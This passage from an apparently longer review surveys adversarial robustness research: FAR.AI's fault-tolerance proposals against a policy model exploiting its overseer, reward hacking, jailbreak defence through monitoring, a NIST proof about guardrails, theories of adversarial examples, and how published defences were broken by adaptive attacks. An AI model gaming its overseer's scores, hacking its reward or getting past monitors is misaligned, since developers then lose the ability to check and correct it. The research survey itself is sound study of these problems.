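Together, the odds imply an 80% chance that the first transformative systems will be exploitable, which is a strong reason to plan for failure. They also suggest that money spent now might buy only a small part of a solution that much larger budgets would produce later, though a late solution would not protect the systems built in the meantime.

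FAR.AI compares fault tolerance to limiting a computer program's permissions instead of trying to remove every bug from it. Developers could keep the main system from querying the tools that inspect it. They could use several independent kinds of check, so that one might still catch a problem if the others failed. They could also periodically return the main system to an earlier version and resume training with an updated overseer, the model that scores its work. The overseer would then only have to avoid being fooled by the same trick repeatedly, and a large difference between the old and new results might reveal that the main system had been exploiting the overseer.

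Some errors are tolerable. FAR.AI imagines a reward model for a self-driving car that gives 1 point for reaching the destination, subtracts 10 for a crash, and mistakenly gives 3 for circling the block when certain stickers are on the road signs. An attacker could waste the passenger's time with the stickers but would not get anyone killed.

Robustness researchers can reply that tolerance only reduces the number of parts that must be robust. FAR.AI agrees that some trusted core has to remain, and warns that several checks can fail together because adversarial examples transfer between models. In a later post, *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?* (2024), it argued that better robustness would reduce reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what its developers wanted. FAR.AI also made an exception to its judgement about neglectedness. It thought researchers concerned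 with catastrophic risk might still find neglected problems in attacks without a perturbation budget, which is close to what Gilmer and colleagues had recommended.

FAR.AI does not seem to have published new odds, but its chief executive, Adam Gleave, has changed his mind about part of the problem. In October 2024, he still described protection against jailbreaks as "far from a solved problem" in *Will Scaling Solve Robustness?*. By September 2025, he was arguing for several layers of defence on The Cognitive Revolution podcast, in *Full-Stack AI Safety*. When he returned in 2026 for *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?*, he said that after a decade of scepticism he now thought defenders could have the advantage in one setting: stopping language models from giving detailed help with harmful requests over a long exchange.

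He reasons that such a model has to understand the harmful aim and keep assisting with it for thousands of words without any monitor noticing, which is much harder to cause than a wrong label on a photograph. He remains pessimistic about requests with both legitimate and harmful uses. The change weakens the claim that nothing is improving. But the podcast's introduction attributes much of his optimism to monitoring of models' written reasoning and internal states, so the change also supports FAR.AI's earlier preference for building protection around a fallible model.

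### A proof modelled on Gödel's

In June 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced a mathematical proof that it said showed no finite set of guardrails can withstand every adversarial prompt. Apostol Vassilev, a senior scientist at NIST, adapted Kurt Gödel's 1931 result that no finite set of mathematical rules can prove every mathematical truth. NIST presented the proof as support for continuously monitoring and updating AI systems.

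Vassilev (2025), in *Robust AI Security and Alignment*, treats prompts as strings of symbols and every decision by an AI system as a computation. *IEEE Security & Privacy* published the article in May 2026. A policy Π determines which prompts the system blocks, and Γ is the set of blocked prompts. In the ideal case prompts can have any length, so Γ is infinite, because anyone can lengthen a forbidden prompt by putting a harmless sentence in front of it. A checker C takes a statement T and a proposed proof p, and returns 1 only if p proves T. The theorem is that for any checker there is a true statement T about the blocked prompts such that

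C(T, p) ≠ 1 for every p.

The statement in the proof is "every program that outputs x is longer than n", where x is a prompt in Γ. Only finitely many programs have length n or less, and each outputs at most one prompt, so the statement is true of infinitely many prompts. Suppose the checker could confirm it for one of them. A program could then search through all the prompts and proofs until it found a confirmed case, and output that x. The program would consist of a fixed amount of code plus the number n, which takes about log₂ n bits to write down. For large n the program would therefore be shorter than n, which contradicts the confirmed statement, so the checker cannot confirm the statement for any prompt when n is large. Vassilev gives a similar theorem for real systems, which limit the length of a prompt.

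NIST's conclusion about guardrails does not follow from the theorem. The checker can't confirm a truth about the length of programs that output a prompt, but that prompt is by definition in the set that the system blocks. A filter can refuse it without knowing the shortest program that prints it. A filter that refuses everything is useless, but no prompt gets past it. If prompts have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, so a list could give the right decision for each. That list would be a finite set of rules that never failed, though it would be far too long to build. The long record of successful jailbreaks is a better reason than this theorem to expect more jailbreaks.

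The theorem also places no limit on robustness to bounded perturbations. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, each with 256 possible brightness levels. If a perturbation can change each value by at most eight levels, each value has at most 17 options, which allows at most 17³⁰⁷², or about 10³⁷⁸⁰, altered images. No computer could try them all, but because the number is finite, it is decidable whether a given network labels them all correctly. The obstacle is the amount of computation required. Mangal and colleagues describe exact checking as NP-complete for neural networks, which means that every known method can take exponentially longer as the network grows.

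Vassilev's practical advice doesn't depend on the proof. He recommends that organisations constantly search for new adversarial prompts, update their guardrails against the ones they find, and prepare to limit the damage and recover quickly when an attack succeeds. The aim is to make finding a new attack take more resources than attackers have. Gilmer and colleagues made the related point in 2018 that a defender who sees an attack first can train on examples of it, and so has a large advantage over one who must prepare for every possible attack.

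Much of that work is adversarial research, even if it isn't called that, so adopting NIST's approach would move money within the field as well as out of it. Robustness researchers can also answer that updates only deal with attacks someone has noticed, whereas a mathematical guarantee covers every attack within its stated limits, including ones not yet invented. Waiting for the next update is acceptable when the failure is a spam message in an inbox, but not when one successful attack could do irreversible damage.

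## Do adversarial examples show a fault in what networks learn?

What robustness research can achieve depends partly on why adversarial examples exist. If they come from a defect in how networks learn, better training might remove them cheaply. If they follow from the data or from the geometry of high-dimensional spaces, funders should expect to pay more for smaller gains. In Communications of the ACM's *Malevolent Machine Learning*, Andrew Ilyas of MIT sees in them "a fundamental misalignment between humans and machine-learning models". Oscar Deniz of the University of Castilla-La Mancha instead blames current forms of machine learning, not the data.

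### Useful patterns that an attacker can reverse

Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, argued that networks pick up real patterns that people can't see. They define a feature as any function f that turns an input x into a number, scaled to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1 over the data. Suppose there are two classes, with labels y = +1 and y = −1. A feature is useful if it agrees with the label on average:

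E[y · f(x)] > 0

It is robust if it still agrees on average after an attacker has added the most damaging change δ that the budget allows:

E[min over δ of y · f(x + δ)] > 0

A non-robust feature is useful but not robust. It predicts the right label on ordinary data, but a small perturbation can reverse it.

A faint tint would be such a feature. For example, each of the 3,072 values in a small image might average 0.01 above mid-grey in one class and 0.01 below it in the other, with random variation of 0.1 per value. A person would be unlikely to notice the difference. But the sum of the differences from mid-grey would average +30.7 in one class and −30.7 in the other, with a standard deviation of 5.5, so its sign would give the right class almost every time. An attacker with the usual ℓ∞ budget of 8/255 could shift the sum by 96, enough to reverse its sign. In terms of the definitions, average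 agreement with the label would fall from 0.98 to −2.1. Standard training rewards only accuracy, so it doesn't discourage a network from using the tint.

To test whether such patterns matter in practice, Ilyas and colleagues tried to remove them from CIFAR-10. They adversarially trained a network and treated the numbers in its second-to-last layer as its features. For each training image, they started from another image chosen at random and adjusted its pixels until the network's features matched those of the original. They gave the result the original's label. Then they trained a new network on the rebuilt images in the standard way and tested it on ordinary images. As a control, they repeated the procedure with the features of a standard network.

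| How the network learned | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.25 | Robust accuracy, ℓ2 budget 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, ordinary images | 95.25% | 4.49% | 0.0% |
| Adversarial training, ordinary images | 90.83% | 82.48% | 70.90% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt from a robust network's features | 85.40% | 48.20% | 21.85% |
| Standard training, images rebuilt from a standard network's features | 87.68% | 0.82% | 0.0% |

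Standard training therefore produced a fairly robust network once the data had changed, which is evidence against explaining adversarial examples by the training method alone. Making the data requires first training a robust network, though, and the new network is much less robust than that one.

### Learning from images that look mislabelled

Ilyas and colleagues then built the opposite kind of training set, in which only non-robust features could help. They used PGD to alter each CIFAR-10 training image, by an ℓ2 distance of at most 0.5, until a standard network gave it a chosen label, and then relabelled the image to match. A picture of a dog still looked like a dog, but its label might now be "frog". They trained a network from scratch on these images alone and tested it on ordinary photographs with correct labels.

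When Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels at random, the new network classified 63.3% of the ordinary test images correctly, compared with 10% for guessing and 95.3% for a network trained on the ordinary images. If PGD had only exploited quirks of the first network, the new network should have learned nothing about real photographs.

In a stricter version of the experiment, Ilyas and colleagues chose the new labels by a fixed rule, so that every dog became a "frog" and every other class also shifted by one. A network that learned from visible features such as ears and legs would therefore call ordinary dogs frogs. The network trained on these images still classified 43.7% of ordinary images correctly and gave the shifted label to only 16.2%. When they used an adversarially trained network to make the perturbations, the network trained on the resulting images classified only 5.8% correctly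 and gave the shifted label to 65.5%. This is good evidence that the perturbations made against a standard network contained patterns that also occur in real photographs of the target class.

The same idea explains why adversarial examples transfer between networks. Two networks that learn the same task are likely to pick up the same faint patterns, so a change that reverses a pattern misleads both. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the fixed-rule images. Adversarial examples made against the original network most often fooled the designs that had learned most from those images.

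On this account, a network that misclassifies an adversarial example is using evidence that predicts the label, although people would not use it. Whether that counts as a fault depends on what the developers wanted the network to learn.

### The replies in Distill

The online journal Distill invited other researchers to respond. Engstrom, Gilmer and colleagues (2019) report in *A Discussion of Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* that Gabriel Goh and Preetum Nakkiran were both sceptical at first, but independently reproduced the training on mislabelled images. Researchers have since argued about what the result means.

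Goh (2019), in *Robust Feature Leakage*, suggested a less surprising explanation. Random labels have no connection to what an image shows, so if the attack slightly strengthened some visible, catlike pattern in every image labeled "cat", a network could learn from that robust pattern. Goh trained a linear classifier that could use only robust features. It reached 23.5% accuracy after training on the random-label images but only 6.81% on the fixed-rule images, which is worse than guessing. Leakage therefore explains part of the 63.3%, but there is no sign of it in the 43.7%.

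Wallace (2019), in *Learning from Incorrectly Labeled Data*, got a similar result without altering any images. Wallace trained a network briefly, to 63.1% test accuracy, and kept only the 18,768 training images that it misclassified, with its wrong answers as their labels. A second network trained only on these images reached 49.7% on the ordinary test set. Wallace argues that the wrong labels carry information about the first network, so the second partly copies it. Ilyas and colleagues replied that copying a network's features helps on real images only if those features are useful, which is what they had claimed. Their reply is fair, but Wallace's result shows that a network can learn from wrong labels even when the images contain no perturbations.

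In the most important reply, *Adversarial Examples are Just Bugs, Too*, Nakkiran (2019) built adversarial examples that carry no useful feature. The attack pushed an image towards a wrong label for one network while keeping ten separately trained networks on the right label. Within the usual ℓ∞ budget, it succeeded against the target network 98.6% of the time, but the examples produced the same wrong label in a new network only 0.8% of the time, compared with 52.1% for ordinary PGD examples. Nakkiran then repeated the fixed-rule experiment with both kinds of example.

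| Examples used for training (ℓ∞ attacks) | Correct on ordinary test images | Gave the shifted label |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PGD | 23.7% | 40.4% |
| Nakkiran's attack | 2.5% | 75.9% |

A network trained on Nakkiran's examples learned only to give visible objects the wrong names, as a person would have from the same images. The results here for ordinary PGD examples are also less dramatic than those of Ilyas and colleagues, because the visible content influenced the network more than the hidden patterns did. How strongly a network prefers non-robust features evidently depends on the attack used to make the training images.

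Nakkiran also described a task with no non-robust features. The images are all black or all white, with slight pixel noise, and 10% of them have the wrong label. On a scale from −1 for black to +1 for white, a simple linear rule would withstand changes of up to 0.9. Nakkiran trained a ResNet18, a standard image network, until it fitted 99.9% of 10,000 training images, including the mislabelled ones. A change of 0.01 then altered its answer on almost every test image. The network had still been robust after one pass through the data. It became fragile by memorising wrong labels, which is plainly a defect of learning.

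Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2019) replied in *Discussion and Author Responses* that they had never meant to say that adversarial examples cannot be bugs. They claimed that fixing the bugs would not be enough, because useful non-robust features would remain. They also noted that Nakkiran's examples do not transfer between models and that networks learn nothing useful from them, which fits their explanation of transfer. The claim they still defend is narrower than the original paper's title suggests, but it is well supported.

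Ilyas and colleagues' definition of a feature is weaker than their experiments. Nakkiran called it vacuous because, for any robust feature, one can construct a non-robust feature that gives the same values on all the real data. Goh (2019), in *Two Examples of Useful, Non-Robust Features*, described "contaminated" features, which are fragile only because something useless is mixed into a robust pattern. Ilyas and colleagues accept that their definition allows such cases, but note that a network relying on such features would have failed the fixed-rule test. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) also challenges the theory, by examining non-robust features in self-supervised learning, where networks train without labels.

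In *Reducing Information Dependency Does Not Cause Training Data Privacy*, Torp, Smith and Breuer (2026) deliberately increased reliance on non-robust features to stop attackers from reconstructing the faces used to train a face-recognition network. They added training steps that do the opposite of adversarial training. Attackers' success rate fell from 84% to 6.5%, and the networks were more accurate than those with rival privacy defences, but also easier to fool with adversarial examples. The feature theory predicts this combination. However, they measured reliance on non-robust features by how easily adversarial examples fooled a network, so their results cannot separate these features from other causes of vulnerability.

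### More features than dimensions

Ilyas and colleagues described which patterns a network uses, but not how it stores them. Gorton and Lewis (2025), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition*, argue that networks are vulnerable because of how they store these patterns. In superposition, a layer stores more features than it has dimensions. A layer of 20 numbers has room for only 20 directions at right angles to one another, so if it stores 100 features, their directions have to overlap. This works because most features are absent from any given input, so few interfere at once.

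The overlap between two features is the dot product of their directions, written c. If an attacker changes the other features by δ₁, δ₂ and so on, the network's reading of a target feature changes by

c₁δ₁ + c₂δ₂ + … + cₘδₘ.

On ordinary inputs, only a few of these terms are nonzero, and the network can suppress them by subtracting a small constant. But an attacker can give every δ the same sign as its c, so that all the terms add up.

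For 100 directions of length 1 in 20 dimensions, the typical overlap cannot be much below 0.2. Changing one other feature by 0.5 then shifts the target by 0.1. If the attacker spreads a change of about the same ℓ2 length over all 99 other features, each moves by only 0.05, but the target shifts by

99 × 0.05 × 0.2 ≈ 1.

The effect is ten times as large. This is the linear argument of Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy again, with features in place of pixels.

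Gorton and Lewis tested the idea on small networks that compress 100 features into 20 hidden units and then try to reconstruct them. They controlled superposition by changing how often each feature appeared, from every input to one input in ten. Networks trained on rarer features stored more of them and were generally more vulnerable to perturbations a tenth as long as the input, except for a dip in vulnerability when features paired up in opposite directions. Gorton and Lewis then adversarially trained the same kinds of network and found that they stored fewer features per dimension. So in these toy networks, changing either superposition or robustness changed the other. The evidence that superposition affects robustness is a little weaker because making features rarer also changes the data, although Gorton and Lewis expect this to make them underestimate the effect.

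Gorton and Lewis's evidence from real networks is indirect. Nobody knows the full list of features in a ResNet18, so they trained sparse autoencoders on its layers. A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to reconstruct a layer's activity using only a few entries from a long list of learned features. Its reconstruction should be worse when the layer has more features in superposition. The error was lower on adversarially trained ResNet18s, and lower still when the training allowed larger perturbations. Gorton and Lewis could think of no explanation other than less superposition, but a robust network's activity might also be easier to compress.

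They also found that PGD images activated 351 entries in the network's last stage, compared with 126 for clean images. This increase would be expected if the attack works through many interfering features. But images made with the one-step fast gradient sign method activated only 128, so not every attack has this effect.

In real networks, Gorton and Lewis could test only whether robustness affects superposition. They could not set the amount of superposition in a ResNet18, so they could not test whether reducing it would make the network robust, which is the question that matters for a remedy. If superposition is the main cause, making a network robust will reduce its capacity, because superposition lets a network behave like a much larger one.

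Elimadi (2026), in *Why Does Robustness Reduce Superposition?*, connects superposition with non-robust features. Elimadi used the same toy networks but multiplied the values of 30 of the 100 features by 6 and those of the other 70 by 0.2. The 70 weak features stood in for non-robust ones. At all four levels of rarity tested, adversarially trained networks dropped exactly those 70 features, while standard networks dropped none at two of the levels. With fewer features to store, the adversarially trained networks had less superposition.

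The explanation is plausible, but the set-up makes the result rather likely. The perturbation had a length of roughly 0.9 or more, a tenth of the average input's length, while a weak feature never exceeded 0.2. An attacker could completely overwhelm any weak feature, so keeping it was of little use. The networks also reconstructed their inputs instead of classifying them. Elimadi identifies real networks as the next step.

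### Errors that come with high dimensions

One explanation of adversarial examples is geometric and doesn't depend on hidden features. In *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) studied the two concentric spheres that Davis later wrote about, using 500 dimensions. One of their networks made no errors on 20 million random points, but PGD found errors on the inner sphere (radius 1) at an average distance of 0.18 from a random point. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart.

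Gilmer and colleagues proved that this closeness follows from the error rate, whatever the model. If a model misclassifies a share μ of the inner sphere in n dimensions, the average distance to the nearest error is at most about

Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) / √n.

Here Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) is the number of standard deviations above the mean that leaves a share μ of a bell curve beyond it. For an error rate of 1% in 500 dimensions, the limit is 2.33/22.4, or about 0.10. For one error in ten million, it is 5.2/22.4, or about 0.23. Cutting the error rate by a factor of 100,000 only slightly more than doubles the limit, because almost all the surface of a high-dimensional sphere lies near its equator, wherever one draws the equator. Even when all the errors lie in a single cap around one pole, which keeps them as far as possible from everything else, most of the sphere is close to the cap.

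The theorem applies only to models that make some errors, and a model can classify the spheres without any. Gilmer and colleagues trained a network whose form suited the problem, and it learned a perfect boundary from unlimited new points but not from a million. *A Spectral View of Adversarially Robust Features* (2018) constructs a robust classifier for the same task from distances between points. Random points are about 1.41 apart on the inner sphere and about 1.84 apart on the outer one, so a threshold between those distances separates the spheres.

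Standard training can make even a perfect decision boundary worse. Gilmer and colleagues started with a network that made no errors and continued to train it. After 1,000 steps its average loss had fallen, but they could find adversarial examples. The loss fell because the network became more confident on typical points, and a few very rare mistakes barely raised the average. Training introduced these errors, and the geometry explains why they were so close to typical points.

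Geometry also explains less about real images. For handwritten digits, Gilmer and colleagues described a hypothetical set of errors that covered 1% of the data and lay an average distance of 6.59 from a digit. An actual network with a 0.7% error rate had errors only 1.3 away, so the shape of the data did not force them to be that close.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, found a closer connection by comparing adversarial examples with mistakes on noisy pictures. Suppose someone adds random noise with standard deviation σ to every value in an image, and the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies. Suppose also that the boundary between right and wrong answers is flat. Only the part of the noise that points straight at the boundary can carry the image across it, and that part has standard deviation σ however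 many dimensions there are. The boundary must therefore lie at a distance of

d = σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ).

With σ = 0.1 and 1% errors, d = 0.1 × 2.33 ≈ 0.23. The length of a typical noise vector, however, does grow with the number of dimensions. For the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image it is

0.1 × √3,072 ≈ 5.5.

A model can thus withstand 99% of random changes of length 5.5 and still make an error at a distance of 0.23, about 24 times closer. In three dimensions, the same noise would typically have a length of only 0.17, so an error at 0.23 would not be surprising.

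Neural networks do not have flat boundaries, so Ford and colleagues checked how well the formula fits them. On CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, most test images had their nearest known error at about the predicted distance. Adversarial training pushed errors further away and also reduced mistakes in noise. Training on noisy images did the same but was less effective against attacks. Several defences that other researchers had already broken also failed to reduce mistakes in noise. The clearest exception was an adversarially trained network for handwritten digits, which resisted small perturbations better but did no better in noise. The connection doesn't extend to every kind of damage. On images with severely altered contrast, an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network was 55% accurate, compared with 85% for a standard one.

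For noisy images, the connection is a theorem that holds for any model. If the model misclassifies a share μ of the noisy copies, with μ below one half, then at least half of the copies lie within σ · Φ⁻¹(1 − μ) of an error. For clean photographs, the connection is only an observation about the networks that Ford and colleagues tested.

These results make adversarial examples less mysterious, because a network can have nearby errors without having a strangely shaped boundary. But as Ilyas and colleagues objected, they don't explain why networks make mistakes in noise at all. Non-robust features are one possible reason, since noise should disturb faint patterns more than strong ones. Another is lack of data. When Ford and colleagues trained a network on CIFAR-10 images with noise of 0.15, it reached 99.9% accuracy on the noisy training images but only 77.5% on noisy test images.

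### Too little data or too small a network

Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, found a similar gap in adversarial training. Under attack, their CIFAR-10 network correctly classified almost all of its training images but 47% of test images, a gap of about 50 points. Without an attack, it correctly classified about 87% of test images, so the failure to generalise mainly concerned robustness.

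They explained the gap with a simple model of data in which each class is a cloud of points in d dimensions. One cloud is centred at θ and the other at −θ. Each coordinate of θ has a size of about 1, and each coordinate of a data point also has random noise of size around d^(1/4). A learner can use a single labelled example as its estimate of θ and classify new points by whether they lie in broadly the same direction. Each coordinate of the estimate is mostly noise, but the noise largely cancels over many coordinates, so the learner classifies 99% of new points correctly.

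An ℓ∞ attacker stops the noise from cancelling. The score of a typical point is about d. By moving every coordinate by ε against the estimate, the attacker can lower that score by roughly ε × d × d^(1/4), which is more than d when there are many dimensions. Averaging n examples reduces the noise in the estimate by a factor of √n, and with it the damage. The learner is safe once ε × d^(1/4)/√n falls below about 1, which requires

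n ≳ ε²√d.

For a fixed ε, robust learning therefore needs about √d times as many examples as ordinary learning. Schmidt and colleagues proved that no learning algorithm can do substantially better on this data. For CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, √d is about 55, but because of the constants in the theorem, √d describes how the ratio grows with dimension and doesn't predict its actual value.

The result depends on the kind of data. In a second model, every coordinate is exactly +1 or −1. Linear classifiers again need many more training examples to be robust, but a classifier that first rounds each value back to +1 or −1 needs no more than usual. Images of handwritten digits are nearly black and white, and adding a rounding step to a network greatly reduced the data it needed to be robust on them. This step does not work for colour photographs, whose pixels take many values. This suggests that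 progress on digits was a poor guide to progress on photographs.

Bubeck and Sellke (2021), in *A Universal Law of Robustness via Isoperimetry*, asked how large a network has to be. They measured smoothness by the Lipschitz constant L, the most that the output can change per unit of ℓ2 distance in the input. With a small L, a small perturbation cannot change the output much. Their theorem concerns a model with p adjustable parameters that fits n examples in d dimensions more closely than the noise in the labels should allow. Leaving out constants and logarithms, it must have

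L ≳ √(nd/p).

The proof relies on isoperimetry, a property of many high-dimensional distributions that makes a smooth function take almost the same value nearly everywhere. The chance that a single smooth function matches n random labels is therefore at most about e^(−nd/L²). A model with p parameters can represent roughly e^p meaningfully different functions, so one of them is likely to fit the labels only if p is at least about nd/L². Rearranging this inequality gives the law.

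To keep its Lipschitz constant L near 1, a model needs about n × d parameters, where n is the number of training examples and d is the number of input dimensions. Fitting the data alone takes only about n. For CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images, n × d is about 154 million. If a network had a hundredth as many parameters, the lowest L it could reach would be ten times as high.

That figure for CIFAR-10 is only a rough guide, because real photographs vary in far fewer ways than their pixels would allow. Bubeck and Sellke therefore prefer an "effective dimension", which they use to predict that a network for handwritten digits needs between 1 million and 10 million parameters. In experiments by Mądry and colleagues, robust accuracy on digits jumped from about 10% to 90% at around 200,000 parameters and reached 95% at around 3 million. For ImageNet, Bubeck and Sellke predict at least 10 billion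 to 100 billion parameters, whereas the robustly trained networks of 2021 had 100 million to 1 billion. They call these comparisons "highly speculative", partly because the theorem is about ℓ2 smoothness and the experiments used ℓ∞ attacks.

The theorem also assumes that the labels contain some randomness, that the parameters are bounded and the function changes smoothly with them, and that the data satisfy isoperimetry or are a mixture of distributions that do. Later papers relax the assumption about the data. *A Law of Robustness for Log-Concave Covariates* (2026) proves the same bound for some distributions with heavier tails, given an extra condition on the model. *A Law of Robustness beyond Isoperimetry* (2022) drops the assumption entirely but yields a weaker bound. One distribution-free bound, which *Does Order Matter* (2026) gives as n^(1/d), is about 1.004 for CIFAR-10 before constants,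 so it rules out very little.

The law gives a minimum size for a robust network, but even a very large network can be fragile. It also applies only to models that fit the noise in their labels. Bubeck and Sellke note that developers might avoid the size requirement by stopping training earlier. In Nakkiran's example of black and white squares, the network was robust until it began to memorise the wrong labels.

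### What each explanation implies for a remedy

Most of these explanations are compatible. A network may learn faint patterns because they are useful, store them in overlapping directions because it has too few dimensions, and misjudge them because it has seen too few examples. Because images have so many dimensions, the resulting errors lie close to ordinary images. None of these causes is necessary in every case. The faint tint would fool even a linear classifier that stores a single feature, and a network trained on Nakkiran's squares was fragile even though the data had no non-robust features. The evidence rules out the claims that adversarial examples are only bugs or only features.

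The explanations differ more in what they recommend.

| Main cause | What should help | Likely price |
|---|---|---|
| Memorised label errors and other bugs | Cleaner labels, earlier stopping | Low |
| Useful non-robust features | Training that discourages their use, or data without them | Some clean accuracy, where those features carry information that nothing else does |
| Superposition | Larger layers, or less overlap between features | Capacity or computing power |
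| Errors in noise, close by because of geometry | Far fewer errors on noisy images | Large reductions in error for small gains in distance |
| Too few examples or parameters | More data, larger networks | Data and computing power |

One way to test whether adversarial examples come from bugs or from useful features would be to train standard networks on much more ordinary data with clean labels. Robust accuracy should rise if memorisation and chance patterns are the main cause, but stay near zero if useful non-robust features are, because more data would only help the network learn those features better.

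Separating the effect of non-robust features from that of superposition is harder. Researchers would need to vary both in the same experiment. They could train image classifiers on data with and without planted non-robust features and, for each data set, vary how much the network's stored features overlap. If interference from this overlap is the main cause, reducing it should protect a network that still uses the planted features, whereas if the features are the cause, only removing them should help. Elimadi's toy data already contain planted features, and Ilyas and colleagues have shown how to filter non-robust features from real images. Researchers still need a way to control superposition in a real network without also changing its size, its accuracy or the features it learns.

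## Can robustness be measured by attacking a model?

Testing an explanation or a remedy for adversarial examples requires measuring robustness, which researchers usually do by attacking the network. A successful attack proves that the network is not robust on that image, because anyone can check that the change is within the budget and that the network's label is wrong. If the attack fails, the network may be robust on that image, or the attack may be too weak. So if an attack leaves 60% of images correctly classified, robust accuracy is at most 60%, but the result doesn't show how far below that it might be.

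The difference has often been large, because many published defences made attacks worse without making networks more robust.

### How a defence can hide its gradients

PGD moves in the direction that the gradient indicates, so a defence can stop it by making the gradient useless. Researchers call this gradient masking, and it doesn't require a real defence. Suppose a network gives the right label a score 10 higher than the only other label. When the network converts its scores to probabilities, the wrong label gets about e^(−10), or 0.00005, and the gradient of the usual loss is small but usable. If we multiply every score by 1,000, the order of the scores doesn't change, so the network gives the same answer to every image and every adversarial example still works. But the wrong label's probability is now e^(−10,000), which a computer rounds to zero. The gradient then becomes zero too, so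 PGD has no direction to follow.

In *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, Croce and Hein (2020) tested a published CIFAR-10 network whose measured robustness depended heavily on the attack. Its clean accuracy was 81.30%. An attack on the usual loss lowered this only to 79.67%, but a combination of attacks lowered it to 40.22%. The network's designers had reported 43.17%, so they must have used a stronger attack than the usual one.

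*Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) describes three ways a defence can hide gradients and how to get round each one.

| What hides the gradient | How an attacker gets a usable one | Example | Accuracy under the designers' attack | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operations with no useful slope | Substitute a smooth approximation when computing the gradient | Thermometer encoding of pixel values | 50% | 0% |
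| Randomness | Average the gradient over many random draws | Random resizing and padding of photographs | 32.8% | 0.0% |
| Very long computations, in which the gradient vanishes or explodes | Approximate the computation, or search only among inputs it leaves unchanged | PixelDefend, which moves an image towards more probable ones before classifying it | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding turns each pixel value into a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. A tiny change to the value usually leaves the row unchanged and occasionally flips a digit, so an attack has no useful gradient to follow. Athalye and colleagues kept the encoding when computing the network's answer, but replaced it with a smooth ramp when computing the gradient. Each step was slightly wrong, but over many steps the attack still found adversarial examples.

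The designers had also combined the encoding with adversarial training and reported 80% accuracy. The new attack reduced this to 30%, well below the 47% that Athalye and colleagues measured for adversarial training alone. The combined network had not learned to resist the new attack because it had trained against a weaker one.

### The record of broken defences

Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. The designers claimed that all nine could withstand white-box attackers, but did not offer proofs. Seven of the defences hid their gradients, and the new attacks broke six of those completely and one partially. The other two used adversarial training, and the researchers could not bring their results below what the designers had claimed.

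The obvious remedy was for designers to use adaptive attacks, which target a defence with full knowledge of how it works, on their own defences. Almost none did so in 2017, but nearly all did by 2020. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues, 2020) examined thirteen defences from leading conferences, most of which their designers had tested this way. It circumvented all thirteen, reducing accuracy well below the published figures, though not always to zero.

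One of the thirteen defenses, called k-winners-take-all, keeps only the largest values in each layer of the network and sets the rest to zero. A tiny change to the image alters which values survive, so the loss jumps about and the gradient at any single point is a poor guide for an attack. The designers reported 50.0% accuracy under attack when they combined the defense with adversarial training. Tramèr and colleagues smoothed out the jumps by averaging the gradient over 20,000 randomly altered copies of the image at each step of their attack, which reduced accuracy to 0.16%.

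Other mistakes were harder to spot. One defence used a separate, adversarially trained detector for each class to reject suspicious images, and Tramèr and colleagues at first expected it to hold. The designers had tested it with an attack that tried to fool the detectors for every wrong class, which wasted much of the attack's budget because an attacker only has to fool the detector for the class that the network predicts. Aiming at one class at a time reduced accuracy from 30% to 11%. In another case, the designers' version of PGD left out the step that keeps only the sign of the gradient.

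The two groups showed that 20 of 22 defences were weaker than claimed. Tramèr and colleagues picked theirs to illustrate different ideas, so this isn't an estimate for all defences, but they dropped none because of how the attacks turned out. The result is reason enough to put little trust in the figures reported with a new defence until someone else has attacked it. Often nobody does. Carlini and colleagues estimated in 2019 that researchers published one re-evaluation for every ten papers proposing defences. The work is also slow. Athalye and colleagues spent five times as long rebuilding the ICLR defences as attacking them.

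Tramèr and colleagues concluded that nobody can automate adaptive attacks, because no single strategy would have worked on all thirteen defences. AI agents may change this. In a 2025 benchmark by Carlini and others, summarised in Talluri's *AUTO-ART* (2026), the best agent succeeded on 75% of simplified exercises but only 13% of real implementations. Current agents can probably do better.

### Signs of a faulty test

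Some results should not occur if an attack is working properly. Carlini and colleagues included many of them in a checklist for testing defences.

| Warning sign | Why it is suspicious |
|---|---|
| A one-step attack beats a many-step attack | Many steps give the attacker more power, so the longer attack has probably got stuck |
| A black-box attack beats a white-box attack | The white-box attacker knows more, so the gradient is probably misleading |
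| Random noise finds errors that a gradient attack missed | A directed search should do better than chance |
| A larger budget does not make the attack more successful | The attacker can still make every change that the smaller budget allowed |
| Accuracy stays above guessing under a huge budget | With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.5, an attacker can turn any image solid grey |
| Doubling the number of steps finds more errors | The attack stopped too early |
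| The attack fails even with a defence's randomness fixed | The randomness can't be the reason, so the attack is probably faulty |
| The testers used only the attack that the network trained against | The network may resist that attack and no other |

Thermometer encoding had shown the second sign. Adversarial examples made on a different network reduced the adversarially trained version's accuracy to 67%, while the designers' white-box attack reduced it only to 80%. This comparison is useful only if the black-box attack is reasonably strong. Tramèr and colleagues note that even the best transferred examples typically succeed less than half the time, so they can rarely disprove a claim of 50% robust accuracy or less.

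Passing every check is weak evidence that a defence works. Carlini and colleagues warn that a completely ineffective defence could pass them all, and that some of the strongest defences of the time, including the one by Mądry and colleagues, did not.

### AutoAttack and the worst case for each image

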